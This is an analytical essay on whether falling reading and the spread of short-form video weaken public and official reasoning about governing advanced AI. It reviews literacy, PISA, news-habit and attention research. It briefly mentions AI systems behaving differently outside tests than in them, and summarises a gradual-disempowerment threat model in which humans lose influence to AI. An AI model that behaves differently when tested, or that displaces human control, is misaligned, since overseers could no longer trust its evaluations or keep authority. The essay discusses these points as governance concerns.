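# Does the Decline of Long-Form Deliberation Weaken Society's Capacity to Govern Advanced AI?

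## The claim and the causal chain behind it

Long-form deliberation means weighing the reasons for and against a course of action at length, through reading, writing or discussion, before deciding. It depends on sustained reasoning, a person's ability to follow or build an argument of many steps without losing track of it. In many rich countries people now read less for pleasure than they did twenty years ago and spend more time on short-form video, such as TikTok, Reels and Shorts, where a recommendation algorithm serves clips of seconds to a few minutes one after another. Several writers argue that this shift is making democracies worse at governing themselves. Some people who think about AI safety have begun to ask what it means for the control of artificial intelligence.

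Governing capacity here means a society's ability to notice and understand a problem, and to choose, carry out and correct a response. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors, whose risks are hard to judge without technical knowledge. Understanding a problem and choosing a response clearly require sustained reasoning. Carrying out the response depends at least as much on money, staff and legal powers, and a society can notice a problem without such reasoning when something goes visibly wrong.

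### The claim at full strength

The risks of advanced AI reach the public mostly as arguments, and those arguments depend on conditions. A reassuring test result means little unless the system behaves the same way outside the test, and a proposed rule helps only if companies cannot easily get round it. A short clip can convey an alarm or a promise about AI, but it has no room for the conditions a viewer needs to judge either. Voters who cannot follow such arguments cannot tell a serious safety law from an empty one, so they cannot reward or punish politicians for passing it. Politicians come from the same media culture and use short clips to win attention, so they also lose the ability to follow these arguments. As people hand more of their reading and thinking to AI systems, they come to rely on those systems when they should be judging them for themselves.

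False claims are also easier to make than to refute. Michael Rushton (2026) explained in *Reading James Marriott's The New Dark Ages* that anyone can assert nonsense in a sentence, while a refutation needs analysis, studies and logic. An audience unwilling to follow the refutation hears only the false claim.

This argument draws on several writers, and its oldest parts predate the smartphone by decades. The American scholar Walter Ong argued in *Orality and Literacy* (1982) that some kinds of complex, logical thought are impossible without writing. The British journalist James Marriott, who relies heavily on Ong, explains why. Someone who improvises a long argument aloud loses track of it and contradicts earlier points, and the listeners cannot go back to check a step. A writer can revise the argument for years, and a reader can reread the difficult parts. Writing also makes an argument less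 emotional, because an author cannot shout, weep or play stirring music on the page. The classicist Eric Havelock had already made a similar argument about history, that Greek philosophy began once people could write ideas down and analyze them.

Neil Postman, an American media theorist, used this line of thought to criticize television in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985). He cited the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas, rivals for a Senate seat, as an example of what print culture could do. Douglas spoke for an hour, Lincoln replied for an hour and a half, and Douglas had a half-hour rebuttal. Television news spent about forty-five seconds on each subject. People therefore took in the news "without context, without consequences, without value", Postman wrote, in a passage that appears in ISI's *How Inattention Is Killing Democracy*.

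The Lincoln–Douglas debates are odd evidence for the superiority of print, since the audience listened to them. Postman's explanation was that people in highly literate cultures learn to talk like books. Henry Oliver, in The Common Reader's *The Death of Print and the End of Democracy?*, thought that speech and writing influenced each other, noting that Gladstone's budget speeches often lasted three hours or more and that Dickens had a large following among people who could not read and knew his novels from hearing them. If Oliver is right, the length and structure of an argument may matter more than whether it is written or spoken, and a society could read much less without losing long-form deliberation.

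Marriott published his version in September 2025 as "The dawn of the post-literate society", which had more than 21,000 likes on Substack a year later. He blames the smartphone, which spread through rich countries in the mid-2010s, for a collapse in reading and a decline in measured reasoning. He argues that video favours charismatic charlatans because it rewards emotion and unsupported assertion, and that the print-based liberal order "may not survive this revolution". His book, *The New Dark Ages*, followed in September 2026.

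The book predicts that people will go on reading messages and instructions but that most will choose not to read anything long or complex, as Paul Sagar (2026), a political theorist at King's College London, pointed out in a sympathetic review. Sagar sets out the argument as follows. Only writing allows long chains of thought that others can check. People who read complex things become able, on average, to think more complex thoughts. Democracy arose in the nineteenth century, after a large reading public had formed, and it would lose its foundation without that reading. By Rushton's account, Marriott's political chapters describe voters who pick a tribe first and then adopt all its positions, and politicians who care more about a fifteen-second clip than a speech.

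Mary Harrington's New York Times essay "Thinking Is Becoming a Luxury Good" (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, with a focus on inequality. As summarised in Blanco's *Thinking as a luxury good* (2025), it argues that affluent families limit screens and pay for schools that teach long reading, poorer families often cannot, and a small elite may keep the capacity for sustained reasoning while the majority loses it. Harrington expects that majority to be easier to manipulate. This would leave the whole debate on a technical subject such as AI testing to a narrow class of people, many of whom work for the companies concerned. Cal Newport's *Why Reading Matters* endorses the journalist Rose Horowitch's even broader claim that the decline of reading will change politics and thought as much as its arrival did.

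### The version about AI

A related argument in AI safety comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how people might gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that made institutions depend on them. In their account, societies start out serving human preferences fairly well, and public reasoning weakens later, as a result of relying on AI.

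In a rival account, well before anyone depended on AI, schools had become worse at producing capable citizens, news media worse at informing them, and governments worse at answering to them. A public weakened in this way hands tasks to AI sooner, notices less of what it has given up, and finds the process harder to reverse. On this view, AI still does harm by speeding up a decline that was already under way.

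Limits on how people use AI could prevent damage that AI causes, but they would not repair a weakness that came first. If the weakness did come first, any plan for AI oversight that relies on an attentive public depends on something that may already be gone. The evidence for this rival account is thin, though. Its supporters point to falling literacy scores, concentrated media ownership and research on whose interests American policy serves. None of these measures how well a public reasons about policy, let alone whether it reasons worse than in 1990. The account does establish that nobody should simply assume public reasoning was healthy before AI.

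### The historical objection

Societies that read widely have also done terrible things. Printing helped unleash Europe's wars of religion, as Sagar acknowledges while praising the book. Alastair Benn pressed this objection hardest in *What did reading ever do for us?*, published in Engelsberg Ideas. He argued that the men who ran the Terror in revolutionary France were highly literate and had systematic plans for reordering daily life, and that Fascism and Communism were movements of ideas that grew out of the same literate mentality. The hardest case is Germany, where nearly every adult could read in the early 1930s. The country had a large press and some of the world's best universities, yet it fell to dictatorship within months in 1933.

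Marriott concedes much of this. Marriott wrote in the 2025 essay that print alone cannot bring peace and democracy, citing the Russian revolution, and that it cannot abolish partisanship and violence, as the aftermath of the French revolution showed. The essay also acknowledges that print carries fake news and conspiracy theories of its own. In the book, according to Rushton, Marriott goes further and accepts that the twentieth century destroyed any hope that high culture protects a society from barbarism. But Marriott still considers print "almost certainly a necessary pre-condition of democracy", and the book attributes the disasters themselves to causes such as economic collapse and military humiliation. Benn, in Engelsberg Ideas, found this too convenient because it credits reading with the achievements of the age but does not blame it for any of the crimes.

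The reply is logically valid, because Germany shows that mass literacy is not enough to keep a democracy alive, and Marriott does not say that it is. But India poses a problem for the claim that democracy *needs* mass reading. Its 1951 census found fewer than one person in five literate, and it held its first general election under universal adult suffrage that same winter. India's leaders and senior civil servants were highly educated, so the case does not rule out that a democracy needs a reading elite.

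Oliver, in The Common Reader, reached much the same conclusion from English history. The most common reading matter of the mid-nineteenth century was probably posters, tickets, handbills, forms and newspapers, and few scholars wrote the letters that drove the Scientific Revolution. Marriott does not specify how much reading a democracy needs or who must do it, and admits in the book that "we simply don't know whether one can survive without the other". He gave a similar answer in Cherwell's *‘We’re hurtling into a new era’* (2026) when asked whether national democratic politics can work with fragmented media.

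Reviewers also criticized the evidence. Marriott reports that English literature students at American universities could not understand the opening of Dickens's *Bleak House*. Anthony Gottlieb pointed out in *Zombie iPocalypse* that the study found that 49 of 85 students at two Kansas colleges struggled with it in 2015, which is little evidence about American students in general. Gottlieb added that Aristotle's pupils and those of Aquinas managed rigorous abstract thought without easy access to books. Both schools had writing, so this counts more against the importance of print than against the importance of writing. The Common Reader offers Spain as a counter-example, where smartphones are widespread but the share of people who read for pleasure has risen every year since 2017.

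In *Literacy Is Another Casualty of the Decline of Democracy* (Jacobin, 2026), John Livesey argues that the decline of democracy caused the decline of literacy, rather than the reverse. He says that mass literacy grew out of the twentieth century's struggles for mass democracy, and that people lost interest in public culture once elites had retaken control of it. If he is right, getting people to read more would treat a symptom of democratic decline.

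The question about AI does not depend on settling most of this. A liberal democracy could survive the loss of the reading habit and still become bad at difficult technical policy, which would be reason enough to worry. And if a reading elite is what matters, legislators, their staff and regulators are the people who need to keep the skill, regardless of whether the wider public does.

### What different kinds of study can show

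Studies of whether media habits damage reasoning differ in how well they can establish cause and effect. A correlational study checks whether two things occur together. Marriott cites a finding of this sort, that TikTok use goes with a higher vote share for populist parties. TikTok may make people populist, populists may like TikTok, or a third factor, such as discontent with the established parties, may raise both. Researchers can adjust for third factors they have measured, but not for those they have missed. A randomised experiment assigns participants by chance, for example to watch short videos or to read. Since the groups are alike on average in every other respect, a difference too large to be luck must come from the task. But most such experiments last minutes or weeks, so they cannot show what ten years of scrolling does to a country. In a natural experiment, chance or geography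 exposes some people to a change and not others, which lets researchers estimate its effect. Natural experiments can cover ordinary life over many years, but their estimates are reliable only if the exposed and unexposed groups would otherwise have developed alike.

Norway provides an example of the last kind. Cable television reached different parts of the country at different times, and Marriott's book cites a study that used these differences to estimate that ten years' exposure lowered IQ by 1.8 points. That is about an eighth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how far scores spread, which IQ tests set at 15 points. The study's design makes the estimate more credible than a plain correlation. Oliver, in The Common Reader, accepted the figure but doubted that an effect of this size could threaten a democracy. It is fair to ask whether the effect is large enough to matter at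 every later step of the argument too.

### The chain, link by link

The claim about AI breaks down into six links. Each could fail separately.

1. Media habits change. People read less at length and get more of their news from short video and feeds. This link breaks if people have mostly moved their long-form attention elsewhere, for instance to audiobooks and long podcasts.

2. Reasoning or learning suffers. People who live on short formats become worse at sustained reasoning, or learn less about politics, or both. This link breaks if the effects wear off soon after viewing, or if people who already disliked long arguments are simply the ones who choose short video.

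3. AI adds to this. It fills feeds with cheap text and video, and it encourages cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task, such as remembering, summarising or judging, to a tool. Some researchers treat the result as an epistemic risk, a threat to people's collective ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. The link breaks if people use AI mainly to understand arguments that they would otherwise never have met. The Common Reader compares such people to the semi-literate, who once heard the newspaper from someone else.

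4. Voters control policy less well. This link breaks if voters never needed to follow the argument because they rely on cues, simple signals such as an endorsement by a trusted group. It also breaks if voters had little control to lose. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded in 2014, from 1,779 American policy questions, that majorities who disagree with economic elites or organised interests generally lose.

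5. Officials reason less well. This link breaks if committees, staff and outside experts do the reasoning, or if eloquent argument was never a sign of good government. British MPs of the 1970s used longer words and made more sophisticated speeches than their successors, Oliver observes in The Common Reader, and the decade was one of the worst for British government.

6. Oversight of AI fails. This link breaks if a small specialist body can do the job whatever the state of public debate. Oversight might also fail for reasons unrelated to anyone's reading, such as lobbying, secrecy or the speed of the technology. The conclusion would then be true and the explanation wrong.

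Links 4 and 5 run in parallel, and depending on how a country makes its decisions, failure among either voters or officials might be enough to produce link 6. Link 3 makes the problem worse, but the argument can hold without it. Suppose, for illustration, that each link except the third has an 80 per cent chance of holding once the links leading to it hold, and that the chances for links 4 and 5 are independent of each other. The chance that at least one of those two holds is 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.96, so the whole chain holds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.96 × 0.8, or about 49 per cent. If oversight fails only when voters and officials both do worse, the figure drops to 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. A person can therefore find every step likely and still have reason to doubt the conclusion.

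Even this is generous, because it treats each link as either true or false, when an effect can also shrink at every step. A loss of an eighth of a standard deviation in reasoning might change very few people's votes, and only some of those votes would depend on the voter's views on AI.

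## How reading, literacy and news habits have changed

### Reading for pleasure

The most detailed record of how much adults read is the American Time Use Survey, in which government interviewers ask a representative sample of people aged 15 and over to list everything they did in the previous 24 hours. *The decline in reading for pleasure over 20 years* (Bone, Bu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 236,270 people from 2003 to 2023, leaving out 2020, when the pandemic interrupted the interviews. The share of people who had read for pleasure on the day they described fell from a peak of 28 per cent in 2004 to 16 per cent in 2023, the lowest in the series.

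The share fell from 28 per cent in 2004 to 16 per cent in 2023, a drop of 12 percentage points, or 43 per cent. Bone and colleagues used data from all the years to estimate a fall of about 3 per cent a year, so their rate does not depend on comparing the highest year with the lowest. At that rate, the share would have reached about 15.7 per cent after 19 years (28 × 0.97¹⁹), close to the 16 per cent observed.

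This steady decline fits poorly with Marriott's view that the spread of smartphones in the mid-2010s is to blame. Bone and colleagues found that a curve fit the data no better than a constant rate of decline. They also cite older studies suggesting that Americans have been reading less for pleasure since the 1940s. Smartphones may have kept an old decline going, but there is no sign in the diaries that they started it or sped it up.

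Average reading time, counting people who did not read at all, fell from 23 minutes a day in 2004 to 16 in 2023. Among those who did read, it rose from 83 minutes in 2003 to 97 in 2023. In UCL's *Proportion of Americans reading for pleasure fell by 40% over 20 years* (2025), Bone took this rise as a possible sign of polarisation, with some people reading more while many stop. But the average among readers would also rise if people who used to read for only ten minutes stopped, even if nobody else read more. The interviewers spoke to each person only once, so the data cannot show which happened.

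In 2023 people with a postgraduate degree were 2.8 times as likely to read on a given day as people with at most a high school education, a wider gap than in 2003. The highest earners were about one and a half times as likely to read as the lowest, and Black Americans about half as likely as white Americans. Women and older people read more, although the over-65s have cut back faster than the young. Americans with advanced degrees have also cut back, from 39 minutes a day in 2003 to 28 in 2018, the largest drop in minutes at any level of education, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Time Spent Reading*. Legislators, their staff and regulators come largely from this group, so the decline would matter even if a democracy needed only its elite to read.

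"Reading" in the diaries covers books, magazines, newspapers, e-readers and audiobooks, but not reading for work or school. Interviewers recorded only a person's main activity, so listening to an audiobook on the way to work would normally count as travel. Their examples of reading did not include phones, tablets or computers, and they probably recorded most online news and blogs as computer use. Until 2006 they also counted Bible reading, which then moved to a religious category, so a small part of the early fall comes from that change. The response rate fell from 58 to 36 per cent over the period. Bone and colleagues expect the category changes to have had little effect on the trend, but they accept that the diaries largely miss reading on screens.

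Earlier surveys disagreed partly because they asked about a whole year. The National Endowment for the Arts found that the share of adults who had read a book for pleasure in the past twelve months fell from 61 per cent in 1992 to 49 per cent in 2022. The Pew Research Center, which asked about books in any format, put the share at about 75 per cent in both 2011 and 2021. Somebody who reads one thriller on holiday counts as a reader in both surveys, but a diary would show them reading on only a few days of the year. The annual figure can therefore stay level while daily reading declines. People also misremember how much they read over a year, and some overstate it because they think they ought to read.

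### What adults can read

People might read less and still read well. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, tests reading with its Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which gives people aged 16 to 65 practical tasks and scores them from 0 to 500. The level descriptions in the table below come from the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* and a summary by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The examples come from Schwartz (2024), *U.S. Reading and Math Gap Is Getting Worse for Adults, Too*.

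| Literacy level | What people at this level can do | Share of adults, OECD average, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or below | At Level 1, find information on a page to answer a simple question in one step. Below it, people cannot compare the dates on grocery labels to see which item came first. | 26% |
| 2 | Find out from a website how to order a recycling cart, or understand a preschool's list of rules. | about 31% |
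| 3 | Work out meaning across larger chunks of text, in several steps. | 31% |
| 4 or 5 | Read long, dense texts over many pages, judge subtle claims about evidence and keep track of conditions. | 12% |

A reader would probably need Level 4 literacy to follow the argument that a test result is reassuring only if an AI system behaves the same way outside the test, at least when the argument appears in a long technical document. Fewer than one adult in eight reads that well. The OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024) reported that the scores of the top tenth of adults have generally improved, so the group does not seem to be shrinking. There has never been a public that could read technical arguments about AI for itself, so the lack of one now is weak evidence about the effects of short video.

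Between 2017 and 2023, the share of American adults at the lowest literacy levels (Level 1 or below) rose from 19 to 28 per cent, while the share at Level 3 or above fell from 48 to 44 per cent, according to *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024), from the US government's education statistics agency, NCES. The remaining share, at Level 2, fell from 33 to 28 per cent. NBC Philadelphia reported that Peggy Carr, then the head of NCES, called the change larger than such tests normally show, since literacy is usually stable. Even after the fall, the average American score of 258 was about the same as the international average of 260.

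Results in other countries varied widely. The OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* compares the 27 countries and regions that took part in both rounds of the survey, six to eleven years apart. Literacy rose in two, held steady in 14 and fell in 11. Scores fell by 23 points in Korea and 21 in New Zealand, but rose by 9 in Denmark and 15 in Finland. Smartphones are about as common in Finland and Denmark as in Korea, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

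Changes in the test might explain some of the measured decline. The 2023 round used tablets and more digital texts, whereas about a quarter of people in the first round worked on paper. Trials by the OECD suggested that scores remained comparable, and the OECD widened its margins of error to allow for the new material. In 2023 it also began to estimate scores for people who could not speak the test language, most of them presumably migrants. It excludes these people when it compares the two rounds because the first round left them out.

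Migration explains more of the change in literacy in some countries than in others. In Germany, the scores of foreign-born adults fell while those of native-born adults rose. In the United States, foreign-born people made up 34 per cent of adults with low literacy in 2012–14, according to the NCES. The University of Hamburg's *Adults with low literacy skills in the United States* (2025) reports that the mix of native- and foreign-born people in that group has stayed stable. The share of US adults with low literacy rose from 18 to 27 per cent between 2012 and 2023. If the foreign-born share of the group stayed at about a third, native-born Americans account for roughly six of the nine extra points. Ageing does not explain much either, because the proportion of low scorers aged 55 to 65 was about the same in both years.

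Some people may not try, because nothing depends on their score. The OECD urges caution about Poland, which had the largest fall, at 31 points, because many Polish respondents answered in unusual patterns. It gave no such warning about the American results, but that does not prove Americans tried as hard in 2023 as before. Carr said it was hard to know why their scores had dropped.

### Teenagers' reading

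Every three or four years, the OECD tests 15-year-olds in a study called PISA. OECD (2026) reported that average reading scores in its member countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, equivalent to about a year and a half of learning. The average is now the lowest on record, but it peaked around 2012, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, so the decline began well before the pandemic.

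The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* examines whether students had become worse at concentrating through a two-hour test. Students were randomly assigned to take the reading section in the first or second hour. If stamina had declined, scores should have fallen most in the second hour, but more often they fell most among students who took reading first. Students were also slightly less likely than in 2018 to give the same answer to every item in a list of contradictory statements, a common sign of inattention. The fall in scores therefore looks like a real loss of reading skill.

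Reading scores fell particularly steeply between 2022 and 2025, and students also got worse at evaluating information and making connections across several sources, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. Of the skills tested, these are probably the closest to what long-form deliberation requires. The share of "hasty" readers, who answer quickly and wrongly, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, but was still only 9 per cent of students.

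Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among advantaged students and by 4 among disadvantaged ones. Advantaged students remain well ahead, but Harrington's argument would predict the opposite pattern, since it holds that affluent families protect their children's ability to read at length. Andreas Schleicher, who directs the OECD's education work, suggested in his foreword to the results that less reading for enjoyment and more skimming on screens might be to blame, but admitted that nobody can say for sure.

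### Falling IQ scores

IQ scores rose through most of the twentieth century and have since begun to fall in several rich countries. Some of the best evidence on the cause comes from Norway, where Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) studied the conscription tests of men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose for men born up to about 1975 and then declined, and the same decline appeared between older and younger brothers. Immigration and a tendency for less intelligent parents to have more children cannot explain a decline within families. The cause must lie in how the younger men grew up, for instance in their schooling or their use of media.

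Nearly all of the decline came before smartphones were common, since men born in 1975 took the test in the early 1990s and the youngest took it around 2010. The timing fits cable television better, and the Norwegian study of its spread found a small effect. In the United States, Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues (2023) found that scores between 2006 and 2018 fell on verbal reasoning and number series but rose on mentally rotating shapes. Their data came from volunteers who took the test online, so the people taking it may have changed too.

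### Where people get their news

The Reuters Institute at Oxford surveys news habits every year, most recently among almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories. Its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that social media and video networks were the most widely used source of news for the first time. Of those surveyed, 54 per cent used them for news, compared with 52 per cent for television and 51 per cent for news organisations' own websites and apps. Ten per cent used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. The figures overlap because most people use several sources.

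Social and video platforms overtook television and news sites and apps as sources of news mainly because use of the older sources fell. Since 2020, television has dropped 13 percentage points and news sites and apps 12, while the platforms have been roughly stable. The proportion of people who get news only from social media and video networks has doubled, but only to 12 per cent.

Interest in news has fallen more sharply. In 2021, 59 per cent of people said they were very or extremely interested in it, but by 2026 just under 46 per cent did. The share who are casual users, who typically see news about once a week and care little about it, has grown from 16 per cent to a quarter. Most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok come across news while they are there for something else. The share of people who sometimes or often avoid the news has risen from 29 per cent in 2017 to 42 per cent.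 This disengagement may matter more for AI policy than the format of the news, because voters who ignore the news will miss both long articles and short clips about AI.

It is harder to say whether news has become shorter. Each week, 77 per cent of people watch news video online, but that figure includes both ten-second clips and hour-long interviews. Television news also had little room for long argument, as Postman complained, so somebody who moves from the evening bulletin to YouTube may lose nothing in length. The drop in the use of news sites is a clearer loss, because many people read full articles there. The survey also measures how many people use a source, not how long they spend on it. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026) notes that the survey runs online and so leaves out people without internet access.

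### The long formats that have grown

While reading declined, other long formats found large audiences. Edison Research, an American polling firm, reported that 17 per cent of Americans aged 12 and over listened to a podcast each month in 2015, and that 55 per cent listened to or watched one each month in 2025. YouTube said in early 2025 that more than a billion people a month used it for podcasts, and that viewers watched over 400 million hours of podcasts a month on televisions. Joe Rogan's interview with Donald Trump in October 2024 ran for about three hours, as long as one of the Lincoln–Douglas debates, and drew tens of millions of views.

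The Reuters Institute found that 11 per cent of people used news podcasts in 2026, the same as the year before, although it probably counted some video podcasts as online video instead. Long interviews also often lack an opponent with time to point out the flaws in an argument, which is what made the Lincoln–Douglas debates useful to voters.

Pew found that the share of American adults who had listened to an audiobook in the past year rose from 11 per cent in 2011 to 23 per cent in 2021. The time diaries already count audiobooks as reading, so this growth offsets the decline in reading only where people listened while doing something else.

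The largest gap in the evidence is data on reading on phones and computers. Roger Bohn and James Short (2009) estimated that Americans' reading tripled between 1980 and 2008 if text on screens is included, though much of that was presumably messages and short pages. Canada's national time diary, unlike the American one, includes online reading. *Sedentary behaviour surveillance in Canada* reports that leisure reading changed little between 1986 and 2015 among people under 50, but fell by about 18 minutes a day among those aged 50 to 64 and by 12 among those over 65, the age groups that read most. Including online reading therefore makes the decline smaller but does not eliminate it, at least up to 2015.

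### From reading to deliberation

Nobody has tracked over decades how often people weigh the reasons for and against a policy at length. In the time diaries, a detective story counts the same as a history of arms control, and someone who gave up novels for long political essays on a phone would probably be recorded as having stopped reading. Reading for pleasure has clearly declined, and the first step in the argument holds to that extent. But much of the lost reading may have had nothing to do with politics, and some of the attention has moved to podcasts and long videos, which these series measure badly.

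Reading tests measure something closer to the skill in question, and their results differ by generation. The strongest adult readers, who include most of the people now writing AI policy, score about as well as they used to. Teenagers' reading scores have dropped steeply, including in comparing and judging sources, and the overall drop was largest among advantaged students, who will make up most future officials. If the loss lasts into adulthood, its main effect on government is still to come, because the 15-year-olds tested in 2025 will begin to vote in 2028 and reach senior posts decades later.

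## What short video does to attention and reasoning

Someone who reads less and watches more clips does not necessarily think worse. Researchers have proposed four ways in which short-form video might weaken sustained reasoning. It matters which is right because some would do lasting damage, while the effects of others would wear off within an hour.

### How it might do harm

The most worrying possibility is that people lose practice at following long arguments, a skill that weakens when they stop using it. *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on short video, describes a related process called habituation, in which people who see a lot of fast, stimulating material respond less and less to slow material, such as a difficult book, and tire of it sooner. Such damage would build up over months or years, and putting the phone away would not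 repair it without renewed practice.

Short video might also train people to switch their attention too readily. Every swipe brings a new subject, so the viewer keeps dropping one train of thought for another. Researchers at San Diego State University based a study of TikTok and news reading on this idea, the "scan-and-shift hypothesis" (SDSU, 2025). One of them had noticed as a graduate student that it took a while to get back into coursework after a break on TikTok, though an effect like that might last only minutes.

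Novelty is also rewarding. The next clip might be better than the current one, and finding out takes one swipe. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people become more sensitive to quick rewards and start to abandon anything that doesn't provide them. DW's *How TikTok-style videos keep human brains hooked on content* (2026) attributes the pull of the clips to the brain's pleasure circuitry. But a person can find a feed very hard to leave and still concentrate well on a book when the phone is in another room.

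Finally, short video takes time away from other activities, even if it doesn't change the mind. *Short-form video platforms drive mobile overuse* used data from 1,764 American phone users to compare people who took up TikTok with people who took up Instagram or Facebook, at a time when only TikTok had short video. Short video raised total phone use by up to 17 per cent and cut the average time people spent away from their phones by 20 per cent. Barwick and Chen used location and app records for university students in China, and found that heavy app users spent less time in study halls, were more often late or absent from class, and slept less. Their figures cover all apps, including games.

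However, people who lose access to a screen do not necessarily read instead. When China restricted gaming by minors, children played much less and used the internet less, but Wang (2026), in *Restricting Video Games in China*, found no clear increase in study time and no detectable improvement in schoolwork. Short video also arrived too late to have caused most of the decline in Americans' reading.

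### What the correlations show

Much of the public alarm about short video and attention goes back to the review by Nguyen and colleagues. After it appeared, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt wrote of "the global destruction of the human ability to pay attention". The review covers 71 studies and 98,299 people, but only 14 of the studies measured cognition, and most of the others dealt with mental health.

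The main result is a correlation of −0.34 between engagement with short video and cognitive performance. A correlation coefficient, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1. A value of 0 means the two quantities have no straight-line relationship, and −1 means that one falls in an exact straight line as the other rises. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with variation in the other. Here, 0.34² = 0.116, so about 12 per cent of the variation in people's cognitive performance is associated with differences in their engagement with short video.

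If short-video use and cognition both follow a bell curve, about 61 per cent of the half who watch more would fall in the lower half for cognition, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. That is a real difference, but it is too small for a teacher to pick out the heavy viewers in a class from their cognitive scores.

The last three rows of the table show how much the result depends on the way a study measured engagement. Brown (2025) drew attention to them in the Reason magazine article *Study: Short-Form Video Isn't Rotting Your Brain*.

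| Pooled result | Correlation (*r*) | Shared variance (*r*²) |
|---|---|---|
| All cognition | −0.34 | 12% |
| Attention | −0.38 | 14% |
| Inhibitory control (holding back an impulse) | −0.41 | 17% |
| Cognition and emotional attachment to the apps | −0.55 | 30% |
| Cognition and scores on addiction scales | −0.37 | 14% |
| Cognition and time spent watching | −0.20 | 4% |

Brown's main criticism is that almost all the cognition studies were designed to examine compulsive use. If watching clips impaired thinking, people who watched for longer should do clearly worse, yet the correlation with viewing time is the weakest of the three. Part of the stronger result may also come from the questionnaires, because addiction scales measure whether people struggle to control their viewing, which overlaps with what tests of inhibitory control measure. Someone with poor self-control will tend to do badly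 on both, whatever clips do to the brain.

The correlation for viewing time may also be weak because people are bad at estimating how long they spend on their phones, and random measurement errors pull a correlation towards zero. If only half the variation in reported time reflected real differences between people, a true correlation of −0.28 would show up as about −0.20 (−0.28 × √0.5). Brown is right that the evidence for harm from ordinary viewing is weak, but the numbers do not show that it is harmless.

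All 14 cognition studies came from China, as Brown also pointed out. Schools, working hours and apps there differ from those elsewhere, and any of these could affect the result, though nothing suggests that Chinese viewers' attention itself works differently. Newer reviews have not solved the problem. Most of the research in *Short video addiction and its impact on cognitive functioning* (2026) is again from China and about addiction.

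The review found no correlation between short video and reasoning, the outcome closest to long-form deliberation. Few studies had examined this link, so the review could have missed a modest effect, but it does not show that short video damages reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues are cautious about cause and effect. They classed 87 per cent of the studies in the review as correlational, and the rest compared groups. Only about half of all the studies adjusted for other differences between people, usually age and sex. About a tenth took account of general social media use, so the effect of short clips is hard to separate from that of social media as a whole. People who already have trouble with attention or anxiety may also turn to the apps for distraction, as Dolan (2025) noted in *Large meta-analysis links TikTok and Instagram Reels to poorer cognitive and mental*.

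Some evidence supports this reverse explanation. Researchers at Graz University of Technology found that people with ADHD have particular difficulty breaking away from short video, according to idw's *Short-Video Algorithms as a Digital Trap for People with ADHD* (2026). The review *Taming the endless scroll?* describes a study of 563 Chinese students whose results fit a statistical model in which inattention leads to boredom, which then leads to problematic viewing. Such a model assumes a causal order and cannot prove it, but this order is at least as plausible as Haidt's, and both could be true.

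### Experiments

Only experiments can properly separate the two directions, and the simplest ones test people right after they watch short clips. In *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions*, Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues (2023) gave 60 people a task in which they had to remember to do something later, and interrupted it with TikTok, Twitter, YouTube or a rest. Only the TikTok group got worse at remembering. In *Swiping Disrupts Switching*, 72 people watched a documentary, half an hour of TikTok-style clips, or nothing, and then had to alternate between two kinds of task. Those who had watched the clips did as well as the others when they had little warning of a switch but, unlike the others, did not use a longer warning to prepare.

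Both results fit the idea that rapid switching causes the harm, and the comparison with longer video suggests that screen use alone does not. But the groups were small, with about 15 to 24 people in each if they were equal in size. Participants were also tested immediately afterward, so the same pattern would appear if the clips only left people distracted for ten minutes.

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial, reported in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health*. They recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada, with an average age of 32, who agreed to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. Half started at once, and the others started two weeks later, serving as a comparison group until then.

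To test sustained attention, participants watched a stream of pictures for five minutes. They had to press a key for each city, which came up nine times out of ten, and not press it for each mountain. The task is dull, and people make mistakes when their minds wander. In the group that started at once, the average accuracy score rose from 2.75 to 2.91. The waiting group went from 2.85 to 2.81, so taking the test a second time did not raise scores by itself. When their turn came, their average rose to 3.00.

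Across both groups, the average gain was 0.23 standard deviations of the change in individual people's scores between tests. Castelo and colleagues compare it to the decline over ten years of ageing, or to a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and those with ADHD. Only about 59 per cent of people in the first group improved during the block, against 46 per cent of those who were waiting, and chance alone could plausibly produce that difference.

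The trial has several weaknesses as evidence about the general public. Most of the volunteers wanted to use their phones less. Only 119 of the 467 kept the block running for at least ten of the 14 days, and the main attention results come from the 244 people who completed the test all three times. People who dropped out had worse attention to begin with. Participants also knew what the study was about. Those on the waiting list reported fewer lapses of attention after two weeks, though nothing had changed for them, which suggests that expectations affected their self-reports. The picture test is less prone to this problem, but people who expect to do better may still try harder.

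The trial also does not isolate short video, because the block removed email, maps, messaging apps and news sites too. Castelo and colleagues found that sleep, self-control, social contact and changes in how people spent their time did not account for the gain in attention. They suggest that without a constant source of distraction people may get to practise focusing on one thing. Participants spent more time on a group of offline activities that included reading books, but less on a group of media that included reading the news.

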